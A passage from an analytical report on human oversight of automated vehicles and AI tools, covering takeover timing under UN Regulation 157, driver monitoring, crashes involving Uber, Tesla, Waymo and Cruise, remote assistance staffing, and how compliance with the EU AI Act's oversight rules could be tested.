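If the driver doesn't take over, the car performs a minimum risk manoeuvre, usually no sooner than ten seconds after the request, though a severe fault can start it immediately. The car normally brakes no harder than 4 m/s², which is firm but well short of an emergency stop. A system may operate above 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during this manoeuvre. The car waits at least three seconds before changing lanes, unless there is good reason to move earlier, so that other drivers have time to react.

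The manoeuvre ends in a minimal risk condition, with the car stopped and stable. The best place to stop is usually the hard shoulder or an emergency bay, but the car may have to stop in its own lane. "Minimal" means the lowest risk available, and a stationary car in a motorway lane is still dangerous. This condition is a safe state under Article 14(4)(e) only if the remaining risk is acceptable, which depends on the traffic behind the car.

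The rules may soon change again. UNECE's *UN R157* (2026) contains a proposal to exempt lane-keeping systems that already have approval under a new, broader UN regulation on automated driving.

### Ten seconds at 130 km/h

Regulation 157 allows automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h, although in 2025 the fastest such system on German motorways, from Mercedes-Benz, worked only up to 95 km/h. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 361 metres in ten seconds. If the driver hasn't responded by then and the car brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 163 metres to stop.

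For a planned event, the car must ask the driver to take over early enough that it can still stop before the event if she never responds. At 130 km/h, that means asking at least 524 metres before the suitable road ends. If she takes 15 seconds to respond, the car will already be braking but will still be on road where it can drive safely. She can miss the deadline and still meet the timing condition from the previous section, because the car acts before harm occurs.

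Driver assistance gives the driver no such margin. Suppose a load falls off a lorry 150 metres ahead, and the assistance system doesn't recognise it. A car travelling at 130 km/h needs about 82 metres to stop when braking hard, at 8 m/s². That leaves 68 metres, so the driver has 1.9 seconds to notice the load, decide to brake and press the pedal. She can manage that if she is watching the road and ready to act, but not if she first has to look up from her phone and work out what she is seeing.

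### Hands return before awareness does

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang et al., 2019) combined 129 studies. Drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to respond to a takeover request or critical event, though study averages ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. They responded faster when the situation was more urgent or they had already practised a takeover, and more slowly when they were holding a phone or tablet.

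Drivers vary widely in how long they take to resume control, although ten seconds seems generous for the average driver. In a simulator study of 26 drivers by Eriksson and Stanton (2017), non-urgent takeovers took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. The slowest drivers might have hurried in an emergency, but a rule based on the average would still leave some people without enough time. Under Regulation 157, the car can start its fallback manoeuvre after ten seconds.

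These figures mostly show when a driver first brakes, steers or otherwise takes control, not when she understands the traffic around her. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) tested awareness separately by showing 34 people animated clips of motorway traffic lasting 1 to 20 seconds. The participants then placed the other cars on a plan of the road and estimated their relative speeds. Placement improved with clip length up to about 7 to 12 seconds, while speed estimates were still improving at 20 seconds.

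At 130 km/h, a car travels 250 to 430 metres in the time those viewers needed to learn where the other cars were. A driver who has her hands on the wheel after three seconds might therefore still misjudge another car's speed and pull out in front of it. The comparison is rough, because watching a clip differs from driving, and a driver who only has to stay in lane needs less information than one who has to overtake.

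Steering also takes time to recover. In a simulator study by Merat and colleagues (2014), drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds after resuming control to stabilise their position in the lane. Gold and colleagues (2013) found that drivers warned five seconds before an obstacle decided faster than those warned seven seconds before, but generally responded worse. A fast takeover can therefore mean either that the driver was well prepared or that she acted before looking.

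Most of this evidence comes from simulators, where participants expect something to happen within the hour. A driver who receives one unexpected request to take over a month may respond more slowly, particularly if the car has handled everything else well. But she may also know her car much better than a volunteer knows a simulator.

Ten seconds seems enough for most drivers to put their hands on the wheel and look at the road, but barely enough for them to understand a complicated scene. Regulation 157 reduces the danger by requiring the car to keep driving during that time. A longer warning of planned events, such as an exit two kilometres ahead, would be safer still, and its only drawback would be interrupting what the driver is watching.

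### What driver monitoring can and cannot detect

The simplest form of driver monitoring measures small forces on the steering wheel. It detects when a driver has let go, but it can mistake a light grip for no grip, and some drivers have gotten around it by hanging a weight on the wheel. Touch sensors in the rim are better at detecting hands, but they don't show where the driver is looking.

A camera pointed at the driver's face can track her head, eyelids and often her gaze. *AI Act and the Auto Sector*, a guide by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, lists advanced driver distraction warnings among the technologies that EU law requires from July 2026. The EU's detailed rules for these warnings allow a driver to look at certain areas away from the road, such as her lap, for up to 3.5 seconds at speeds above 50 km/h. At 130 km/h, the car covers 126 metres in that time. A shorter limit would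 catch more dangerous glances but produce more false alarms, and irritated drivers may switch the warnings off.

Cameras can fail when dark glasses, strong sunlight or a hand hides the driver's eyes. Cars with automated lane keeping therefore check more than one sign that the driver is available, such as blinking or a deliberate movement. The car treats her as unavailable unless it has detected at least two of these signs within the last 30 seconds. This tests whether she can respond to a request to take over, so it doesn't require her to watch the road.

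A driver who looks at the road but isn't thinking about it is a harder problem. UNECE states that monitoring systems cannot yet directly assess cognitive disengagement. Regulation 171 defines driver disengagement as the system's determination that the driver is currently unable to supervise and intervene, so a driver who stares ahead while planning her holiday does not count as disengaged unless the system can detect it.

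In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues had 76 people supervise a highly reliable but imperfect car on a test track for about half an hour. The car then failed to avoid an object in its path, either a stationary car or a large rubbish bag. Twenty-one people (28%) crashed even though they had their eyes on the object, apparently because they expected the car to deal with it. Warnings that kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel did not prevent these crashes.

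A test track may have encouraged people to trust the car, because they could assume that the researchers wouldn't let them be hurt. But the experiment does show that cameras and steering-wheel sensors can't reliably measure whether a driver is ready to intervene, because a driver can watch the road and hold the wheel while still waiting for the car to brake.

Many partial automation systems have had weaker safeguards than the technology allows. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, assessed the safeguards in 14 of these systems. Its criteria included how well the systems monitored drivers and what they did when drivers failed to respond. It rated eleven "poor", two "marginal" and one "acceptable".

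EU law also limits what anyone can learn from monitoring drivers. Drowsiness and distraction warning systems may keep only the data they need, must delete it immediately after processing and may not give it to third parties. This protects drivers from having their faces recorded for an insurer, but it also prevents a manufacturer from using the data to find out whether its drivers become less attentive over the first year.

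### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and an Uber employee sat behind the wheel to watch the road and intervene if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and published its findings in 2019.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 70 km/h and was roughly 110 metres away. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. The software was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

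The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact. But Uber had programmed it to wait one second before reacting to an emergency, because the software produced too many false alarms. Uber relied on the operator to intervene during that second, but the car did not sound a warning until 0.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its test system was driving.

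The operator had been looking down at her phone for much of the trip, and looked up about a second before the collision. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also found that Uber had contributed through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective supervision of its operators and a lack of measures against complacency.

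A few months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew in each car from two people to one. It filmed the operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. A second person might have noticed the phone, and regular reviews might have revealed the habit before anyone died. Arizona prosecutors did not charge Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the impact or at least reduced it, so there is some reason to blame her. But Uber had given one person a monotonous monitoring task, late at night, with a car that usually needed no help. All the causes of inattention described earlier were present, and Uber controlled most of them.

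### Tesla's recall and the review of its remedy

Tesla's Autopilot is a level 2 system, so the driver has to supervise it throughout. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States after an investigation by the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA. According to the recall notice, the controls on Autopilot's steering function might not be enough to prevent drivers from misusing it, although Tesla didn't agree with NHTSA's analysis. The remedy was a software update with more prominent warnings, extra checks on drivers' attention and a suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings.

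When NHTSA closed its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024, it sorted 467 crashes into three groups. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle although an attentive driver would have had time to respond. In another 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions. In the remaining 111, the car left the road after the driver inadvertently switched off Autopilot's steering. NHTSA also identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a part.

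NHTSA had enough data on 109 of the frontal crashes to estimate when the hazard became visible. In 59 of them, an attentive driver could have seen it at least five seconds before impact. A car travelling at 130 km/h covers 180 metres in that time, which is enough for an attentive driver to brake to a stop. The drivers in these 59 crashes had the controls and the time to override the car, but did not notice that they needed to.

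The 211 frontal crashes are good evidence that many drivers were not supervising, but the figures don't show that driving with Autopilot is more dangerous than driving without it. That comparison would require knowing how many kilometres people drove with and without it, on what roads and in what weather. Tesla regularly publishes figures in which cars using Autopilot crash less often per mile, but drivers use it mostly on motorways, where crashes are rarer anyway.

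When NHTSA closed the investigation, it immediately opened another into whether the remedy worked. It cited crashes in cars that already had the update. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse that part. A measure against overreliance is unlikely to help much if the people who rely on the system most can turn the measure off. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion to the second investigation.

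### The Benavides verdict

In April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction where the road ended, and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $129 million, with Tesla's share about $43 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, but Tesla could still appeal.

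McGee testified that he had trusted the car to warn him and brake if something was in front of it. He had also kept his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the speed control and prevented the car from braking. Tesla argued that this made the driver solely responsible, since no car would have prevented the crash under those conditions. The families argued that Tesla had sold Autopilot in a way that encouraged such trust and had let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for.

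The jury could accept parts of both arguments by dividing the responsibility. McGee overrelied on the car's braking while overriding it, apparently without realising he had overridden it. He had the power to intervene that Article 14(4)(d) would require, but he used it by mistake and lost the protection he was counting on.

### When the override is the mistake

An override takes effect immediately, but the driver may need several seconds to understand what she has done. If her knee knocks the wheel, she may switch off the automatic steering without noticing and drift out of the lane. This may have happened in some of the 111 crashes that NHTSA attributed to inadvertent disengagement. With Autopilot, the speed control could stay on after the steering was switched off in this way, so the car would still appear to be driving itself.

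A manufacturer can prevent accidental overrides by requiring more force on the steering wheel. But if the required force is too high, a driver who swerves to avoid a child may take control too late. Suppose drivers make 100 accidental movements of the wheel and ten deliberate ones to avoid a collision. With a low force threshold, all ten deliberate movements override the car, but so do 40 accidental ones. With a high threshold, eight deliberate movements and two accidental ones override it. The high threshold prevents 38 accidental overrides but blocks two necessary ones, so it is worse if blocking a necessary override does more than 19 times as much harm as allowing an accidental one.

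These numbers are invented, but a blocked swerve could easily do 19 times as much harm as an accidental override that the driver corrects at once. It is much less clear that it would do 19 times as much harm as an override that the driver doesn't notice because she is watching a film.

Regulation 157 makes the threshold for taking over by steering depend on the driver's attention as well as the force and duration of her input. A light push on the wheel is probably deliberate if she is looking at the road, but probably accidental if she is turned towards the back seat. However, the camera measures only gaze, so the car may misjudge a startled driver who grabs the wheel before she looks up.

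The introduction to Regulation 157, as published by UNECE, states that the driver can override the system at any time. But a later paragraph allows the car to reduce or suppress the effect of her input if it detects that the input creates an imminent risk of collision. This could save a driver who wakes from a daydream and steers towards a lorry beside her. But it also gives the final decision to the system whose errors she is supposed to correct. If the system has falsely detected the lorry, it may stop her from avoiding a real danger on her other side.

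Such a power seems justified when the car has strong evidence of a collision and the driver has just been doing something else. It is harder to justify in an assistance system, where the driver has supposedly been watching the road and may have seen something the sensors missed. Regulation 171 therefore requires that the driver can safely override or deactivate the system at any time.

The European Union requires all new cars to have emergency braking and emergency lane keeping, and it makes these systems easier to override than to switch off. The driver must be able to override an intervention as it happens. To switch either system off, she has to carry out a sequence of actions, and it comes back on the next time she starts the car.

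Pressing the accelerator is the most ambiguous override, because drivers do it for many reasons and sometimes just leave a foot where it was. Under Regulation 157, accelerator input above a reasonable threshold must trigger a takeover request, so the driver knows she needs to take over. An assistance system can't issue such a request, because the driver is already responsible for driving. But it could sound an alarm when she holds the accelerator down while looking away from the road, which might have made McGee look up before the junction.

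## Driverless vehicles and their remote overseers

A driverless taxi has nobody aboard who can brake if its software fails to detect an obstacle. A passenger can call for help but isn't supervising the car, which often travels empty. Anyone overseeing it has to do so from an office, possibly on another continent.

Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't bind carmakers directly, but its list of the abilities human overseers need is a useful test for the remote staff of driverless cars. A designated overseer would have to be able to notice a fault, override the car's decision and stop the car. Whether remote staff can do any of this depends on which of three jobs they have.

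### Driving, assisting and monitoring from a distance

| Job | What the person does | Can she override the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|
| Remote driving | Steers, brakes and accelerates over a network link | Yes, while the link works |
| Remote assistance | Answers the vehicle's questions, approves a manoeuvre or suggests a path | No, she can only advise, and the software may reject her advice |
| Fleet monitoring | Watches the state of many vehicles and deals with breakdowns and emergencies | Not while it drives, though she may be able to take it out of service |

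In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies what their remote staff do. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, replied that its specialists can only give information and advice, and that its lorries have no function for remote steering or braking. If nobody answers a lorry's request, the lorry should still be able to pull off the motorway safely. Zoox's staff monitor the fleet, but they guide a vehicle only when it requests help.

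Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort. An operator can take control only if the car is stopped or nearly stopped and its software grants access, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). An operator therefore couldn't use remote driving to stop a Tesla that was heading at full speed towards something its software had missed.

Waymo, which had about 3,000 vehicles in six US cities in February 2026, rejects remote driving. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote agents are on duty at any time, and they don't watch any vehicle continuously. They answer specific requests, and the software may use or reject each answer. In its letter to Markey, Waymo says that about half of its agents work in the Philippines, while a team in the United States handles collisions and contact with the police. That team has a tool that prompts a stopped car to move off a fast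 road at 2 mph, but nobody has used it outside training.

A Waymo remote agent would make a poor designated overseer because she can't intervene on her own initiative. The software sends her a question only when it has low confidence about something, such as roadworks, so she doesn't hear about the mistakes it makes with high confidence. A recruiter in her position would see only the applications that the ranking tool had marked as doubtful. Other people at Waymo have the power to stop cars, and they can suspend the service across a city.

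### When advice works as permission

An agent may also propose a path, which the software checks while it "independently remains in control of driving" (Waymo, 2024). The software does the steering, but when a car has stopped and is waiting for an answer, the agent's answer can determine whether it moves.

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered no, and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed it, and there was no crash. The findings are preliminary, and the NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

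All seven companies had assured Senator Edward J. Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from his office, cites the school bus incident as a reason to doubt this and raises the possibility that the agent lacked a US driving licence or was looking at outdated images. Neither explanation seems likely, because the agent worked in Michigan and a delay of a fraction of a second would not hide a stationary bus.

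More plausibly, the software can check some kinds of advice but not others. If an agent suggests a path that crosses a cyclist's, the car's sensors can detect the conflict. If the agent wrongly answers a question about what the car is looking at, the software may lack the information to reject the answer. In Austin, the car had correctly decided to stop, but the person's wrong answer led it to change that decision.

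### Whom the law puts in charge

Legislators have given different answers to the question of who oversees a vehicle without a driver.

| Rules | Who oversees | Power over the vehicle | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany's Road Traffic Act | The Technical Supervisor, a natural person | Approves manoeuvres and can deactivate the driving function | In force since July 2021 |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | A remote intervention operator, if the safety concept includes one | May assist but not drive | In force since September 2022 |
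| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | A licensed operator, which is normally a company | Left largely to regulations and licence conditions | Passed, with the full system planned for the second half of 2027 |
| California's vehicle rules | The company that holds the permit | Depends on the company's design | In force, with extra emergency duties from July 2026 |
| UN regulation on automated driving | Depends on the manufacturer's safety concept | Depends on the same concept | No approvals possible before 2027 |

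Germany's Technical Supervisor comes closest to the designated overseer described in the AI Act. When the vehicle can't continue by itself, it proposes a manoeuvre, and the supervisor decides whether to approve it. She doesn't have to watch the vehicle constantly. The vehicle must not carry out a manoeuvre she specifies if it would endanger people, so her power to move the vehicle is much weaker than her power to stop it. A separate German ordinance has allowed remote driving on a trial basis since December 2025.

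The EU regulation governs the approval of vehicle types, while member states decide whether to permit a service. Its original version covers only small series, which for cars means at most 1,500 of one type a year. The European Commission announced in 2025 that it would loosen this limit. Any new rules on AI safety components will have to take Article 14 into account.

British law makes the licensed operator responsible for detecting and responding to problems during a journey. But under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention" in the driving. If a company paid someone to watch each car and brake in time, the cars would therefore not count as self-driving. This is odd from the perspective of Article 14, which treats the ability to intervene as part of oversight. The government has planned pilot taxi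 services under separate permits from spring 2026, while the full system is being prepared.

California requires a communication link that lets remote staff locate a driverless car, check its status and talk to its passengers, but it doesn't require that staff be able to override the car's driving. Under a state law that applies from July 2026, a company must direct its cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of receiving an emergency message. No federal standard governs remote assistance, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Markey announced a bill that would set rules on where remote staff work, their qualifications, network delay and reporting.

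The draft UN regulation would require manufacturers to present a structured safety case for their system and then monitor it in service. UNECE's working party on automated vehicles approved the draft in January 2026 and sent it for a vote planned for June. A UN regulation enters into force at least six months after adoption, so manufacturers cannot obtain approval under this one before early 2027.

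### What distance does to the timing

Network delay attracts the most attention. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports concern in Congress that some of Waymo's staff work 8,500 miles from the cars. Waymo puts the median one-way delay at 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those abroad. A car at 50 km/h travels about four metres in the time a signal takes to reach a US centre and return, and about seven metres if the centre is abroad.

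The communication delay between vehicles and their remote operators varies widely among companies, and no rule limits it. May Mobility told Senator Edward J. Markey's staff that its delays were up to 500 milliseconds. Motional's delay was 300 milliseconds from the car to the operator but only 80 in the other direction. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote *driving* dangerous, but nobody has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance.

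When a remote operator assists a car, the operator adds far more delay than the network. In the experiment with animated traffic clips described earlier, people needed about 7 to 12 seconds to learn where the other cars were, during which a car at 50 km/h covers roughly 100 to 170 metres. Moving an operator from Manila to Michigan would shorten the signal's round trip by a fifth of a second, which matters little if she then needs ten seconds to understand the scene. Waymo states that its requests for assistance aren't designed to help avoid collisions, and operators would be too slow to do so.

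A remote operator also sees only what the sensors record. She can't feel a bump, lean out of a window or ask a bystander what happened. She may join in the middle of an event, without having seen what led up to it. A driver who had just seen a pedestrian disappear in front of her car would know that the person could be underneath it, but an operator who connected a moment later might see only an empty road.

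### Forty operators and 600 extra requests

Remote staff also share their attention among many vehicles. Suppose a company has 3,000 vehicles on the road, each vehicle sends one request every four hours, and each request takes an operator two minutes. That makes 750 requests and 1,500 minutes of work per hour, which keeps 25 operators busy. If the company has 40 on duty, it can cope with ordinary fluctuations in demand.

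Now 600 more requests arrive at once. Forty operators can handle 1,200 requests an hour, but ordinary requests take up 750 of those, leaving 450 for the backlog. Clearing it takes 600/450 hours, or 80 minutes. If the operators take requests in order, the last of the 600 vehicles waits half an hour, and a vehicle that sends an ordinary request at the end of that half hour has 375 others ahead of it. With 70 operators, the backlog would last about 27 minutes, and with 25 it would never clear.

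These figures are invented. Waymo describes a typical exchange as lasting only seconds, and at 20 seconds per request, about four operators could handle the ordinary load. But the example also assumes a single burst of requests, whereas a power cut keeps producing them. If 800 cars each reach a dark traffic light and send a request every ten minutes, and each request takes two minutes, the company needs another 160 operators until the power returns. Keeping that many people on standby would be very expensive, so the company has to reduce the number of requests or take cars off the road early.

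At a San Francisco hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to give the ratio of remote operators to vehicles, according to the SFCTA, the county's transport authority. Waymo's figures from two weeks earlier imply about one agent for every 43 vehicles in the fleet. The ratio would be of little use to the city without the number of requests per vehicle, and all seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their staff help.

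### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a car may also ask a remote agent to confirm that it can go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had few cars. Its fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but the requests piled up, and some cars waited for an answer.

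In a timeline for the state's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its vehicles spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. During the first hours, they had no notable trouble with dark traffic lights. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and answers slowed. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Its vehicles made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that fell under the regulator's definition of needing outside help. In over 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest somebody had to fetch it. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as traffic jams, so the total overstates the effect of slow answers. (The SFCTA writes that over 1,500 *robotaxis* stalled, which seems to confuse stops with vehicles.)

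*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account of how the waiting affected other people. A stationary Waymo car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Others got in the way of fire crews at two fires, one of them at the substation. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes. The calls took more than two and a half hours in total, most of it on hold.

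City staff identified 42 incidents involving driverless vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came through 311, the city's non-emergency line. Staff put emergency work ahead of recording incidents, so the true number is probably higher. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. Suspending rides stops new trips but does not clear cars already standing in junctions.

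So for some hours, the people who could in practice override these cars were firefighters, who could take one over and drive it out of the way. San Francisco's officials said at the hearing that this wasn't the firefighters' job, and Waymo agreed. The city has asked regulators to require emergency plans that expand as a company's fleet grows, and joint exercises to test them.

Waymo's remedies partly reduce the human role. A sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights now sets off an internal alert, so staff can react sooner. Staff can also mark an area as without power, which lets the cars there proceed with fewer requests. Reducing requests seems sensible for a manoeuvre the software had performed thousands of times in one day, but it would be easier to judge if Waymo published how often agents' answers changed what its cars did.

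### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, also in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her at about 30 km/h, ran over her and stopped. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructed the sequence from two investigations that Cruise commissioned.

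The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact and began to move again 0.05 seconds later. Its software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and was moving the car toward the roadside, which was its minimal risk condition. The pedestrian was still underneath, and the car dragged her about six metres at up to 12 km/h.

Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car's cameras and microphones within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. One of them described seeing the pedestrian flung onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps. The software still had not recognised that someone was trapped, but it detected a slipping wheel and stopped the car after 8.8 seconds. Otherwise the car might have dragged her as far as 30 metres.

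No human could have overridden the car in 0.05 seconds. Even someone watching this one car from the moment of impact would have had less than two seconds to grasp what had happened and stop it from moving off. Koopman argues that the car should have needed approval from the remote staff before it moved again. It would then have stood still for as long as they took to look at the pictures. The case for such a rule is unusually strong here because the staff apparently understood within seconds what had happened, which the software never identified.

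A software change could have achieved much the same result. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and, according to NHTSA, described the defect as the car trying to pull over after some collisions when it should have stayed where it was. But such a fix depends on the software recognising those collisions, and the original problem was that it misjudged one.

The remote staff's knowledge also didn't reach the people who needed it. The staff seem to have known about the dragging almost at once, yet Cruise's crisis team had to work it out for itself early the next morning, as Koopman notes. By then more than 100 employees knew, according to the law firm's report in Cruise (2024), including some of those who briefed officials later that day. The briefers relied on a video to show the dragging and didn't mention it, and a poor internet connection probably kept several officials from seeing it clearly. California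 suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later.

Waymo's cars are also designed to pull over after a collision even if no remote agent has confirmed that one occurred. Events happened in a better order, however, in a Santa Monica crash that the NTSB is investigating. A Waymo car hit a schoolchild, who suffered minor injuries, and stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote agent called the emergency services and only later directed the car to the kerb.

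### Does an override make a driverless vehicle safer?

People who favor giving a human the final word can cite the Cruise incident. The software misread the scene, and the system was not designed to let a human who understood it correctly intervene. People also tend to be good at interpreting police officers' gestures, smoke and oddly parked ambulances. But the evidence is thin. It consists of individual cases, and companies don't publish data on how often remote staff prevent harm.

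However, the power cut is good evidence that waiting for a person can do harm, and the school bus incident is a clear example of human error. Both were failures of remote assistance, in which the person supposedly only advises. Full remote control would presumably be more vulnerable to delay, and a wrong command would take effect immediately.

Security is the third objection. In 2015 the researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep on a motorway from miles away, through its internet-connected entertainment system, and the manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. They showed that a remote attacker can reach a car's brakes and steering, although they did not use a channel built for human oversight. Aurora argues that because its lorries accept no remote steering or braking commands, neither its staff nor an intruder can drive them remotely. An attacker who could send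 a stop command to a whole fleet might still do serious damage, for example by blocking ambulances with a few hundred taxis stopped at junctions.

The accuracy condition helps explain why the cases support different conclusions. Suppose remote agents correct 60% of the software's wrong decisions and spoil 1% of its right ones. If the software is right in 99% of the cases it sends them, in every 1,000 requests they correct six errors and introduce about ten. If it is right in only 80%, they correct 120 and introduce eight. Asking is therefore worthwhile when the software is really unsure. Waymo's letter states that its cars may ask for more context even when they could confidently proceed, which is when a person is least able to improve the decision.

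Instructions to stay put and instructions to go also need different treatment. Staying put after a collision is usually safe in a city street, although waiting for a human to lift the instruction delays other drivers. An instruction to go is riskier because it can override justified caution, as it did in front of the school bus. A reasonable design would make a car wait for approval after any impact with a person, and require a second look before an agent's answer could send it past a possible school bus. If nobody answers a routine question about a dark traffic light within a few seconds, the car should be able to proceed alone, provided its own sensors show a clear junction.

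Neither rule is safe on a motorway. If a car stays in a fast lane with someone trapped beneath it, another vehicle may hit them both, but if the car moves, it may kill the trapped person. A remote overseer has to decide quickly, so the screen must show the collision first. In the example with 600 extra requests, a company that answered them strictly in order could leave that car waiting for half an hour behind requests about traffic lights.

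## How compliance is tested and who answers when oversight fails

When a recruiter approves a bad shortlist from an AI ranking tool, hardly anyone notices, least of all the applicants she should have invited. The company that sells the tool must still show, before selling it, that a person can oversee it effectively.

### The provider assesses itself

Evidence of compliance starts with the technical documentation, which the provider must complete before sale and keep up to date. Annex IV of the AI Act requires this documentation to include an assessment of the oversight measures needed under Article 14.

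The provider of a hiring tool checks for itself whether that assessment is good enough. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, systems under points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which include recruitment tools, go through internal control, a procedure that involves no outside body. Under the steps reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17, examines its own documentation against the Act's requirements, and verifies that its design process matches that documentation. Article 9 also requires the provider to test the system, but none of these steps expressly requires it to watch a recruiter use the tool.

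Some biometric systems need an outside assessment, mainly when the provider has not fully applied harmonised standards. Under the procedure on the European Commission's *Annex VII* page, an independent assessor called a notified body examines the technical documentation and the quality management system, then continues to monitor the quality management system. Medical devices and other regulated products go through the assessment that their own sector's law requires.

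Once the Commission has cited a harmonised standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply. This makes self-assessment easier, because an authority that disagrees with the provider has to show why. The unfinished draft standard on human oversight has a clause headed "Testing for automation bias", according to DIN's table of contents. The text of the clause is not openly available, but it must be short, because the table puts it on the same page as the clause before it and the start of the one after. That leaves room to require a test, but hardly enough to describe how to run one.

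Laux and Ruschemeier see a gap earlier, when the tool is classified. Here too, the provider decides for itself whether its tool is exempt from the high-risk class under Article 6(3), and the criteria do not mention automation bias. A tool that supposedly only supports a human decision may in practice determine it. They would require the provider to check the tool against Article 14(4)(b) before claiming the exemption. This seems sensible, because otherwise the duty to counter automation bias would not apply to a tool whose provider had underestimated that bias.

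### Checklists and experiments

Langer and colleagues expect compliance testing to fall somewhere between two extremes. At one extreme, an auditor uses a checklist to confirm that the overseer has been told about automation bias and adequately trained, and that there is a stop button. At the other, researchers measure whether real overseers monitoring a system detect its errors and override the right outputs.

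A checklist works well for some requirements. An auditor can check in a minute whether the ranking tool has a stop button. But a recruiter who reads the warning banner every morning and then invites the tool's top five candidates would pass all three items above.

Experiments measure what Article 14 is meant to achieve, but designing and interpreting them requires expertise. A result from one setting may not hold in another, and nobody has settled how often to repeat the experiments. Langer and colleagues also worry that small companies, which have no compliance department, might give up on AI if the standards are unclear.

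One proposal is to combine checklists with experiments, for instance by adding an experiment when a checklist gives no sufficiently clear result. That would miss the worst case, in which a recruiter who catches no errors still clearly passes the checklist. This can happen because a checklist establishes that a control exists, but not whether anyone uses it.

Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing every oversight arrangement could be the gold standard, but they expect lawmakers and standards bodies to find it too costly. Their alternative is a checklist of the known causes of automation bias and their remedies, verified by psychologists. The checklist could include how many files the recruiter gets per hour, which is a better indicator of her oversight than whether she has attended a course.

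The provider and the employer could also divide the work. The provider would run the experiment once for each version of the tool, at several workloads, and publish the results. If recruiters caught 60% of errors with three minutes per file and 25% with 30 seconds, an employer would need only a checklist to confirm that its own recruiters got three minutes. (These rates are invented, and an employer with very different applicants would still need its own test.)

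### A test for the ranking tool

Suppose again that the tool marks each applicant as suitable or unsuitable and is right 95% of the time. To test oversight, the provider hires people who screen applications for a living, because its own engineers know too well where the tool fails. It gives the screeners the workload that the instructions for use allow. It plants errors modelled on the tool's real mistakes, at the tool's actual error rate, and doesn't tell the screeners how many there are. It sets the pass mark beforehand so that it can't explain away a poor result.

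The test estimates h, the rate at which people reject wrong marks, and f, the rate at which they reject right ones. The standard error of h is √(h(1 − h)/n), where n is the number of planted errors, and a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. If h is 0.6, the standard error is 11 percentage points with 20 planted errors and 3.5 points with 200. The intervals below come from an exact method, which gives slightly different results from this formula in small samples.

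| | 20 planted errors | 200 planted errors |
|---|---|---|
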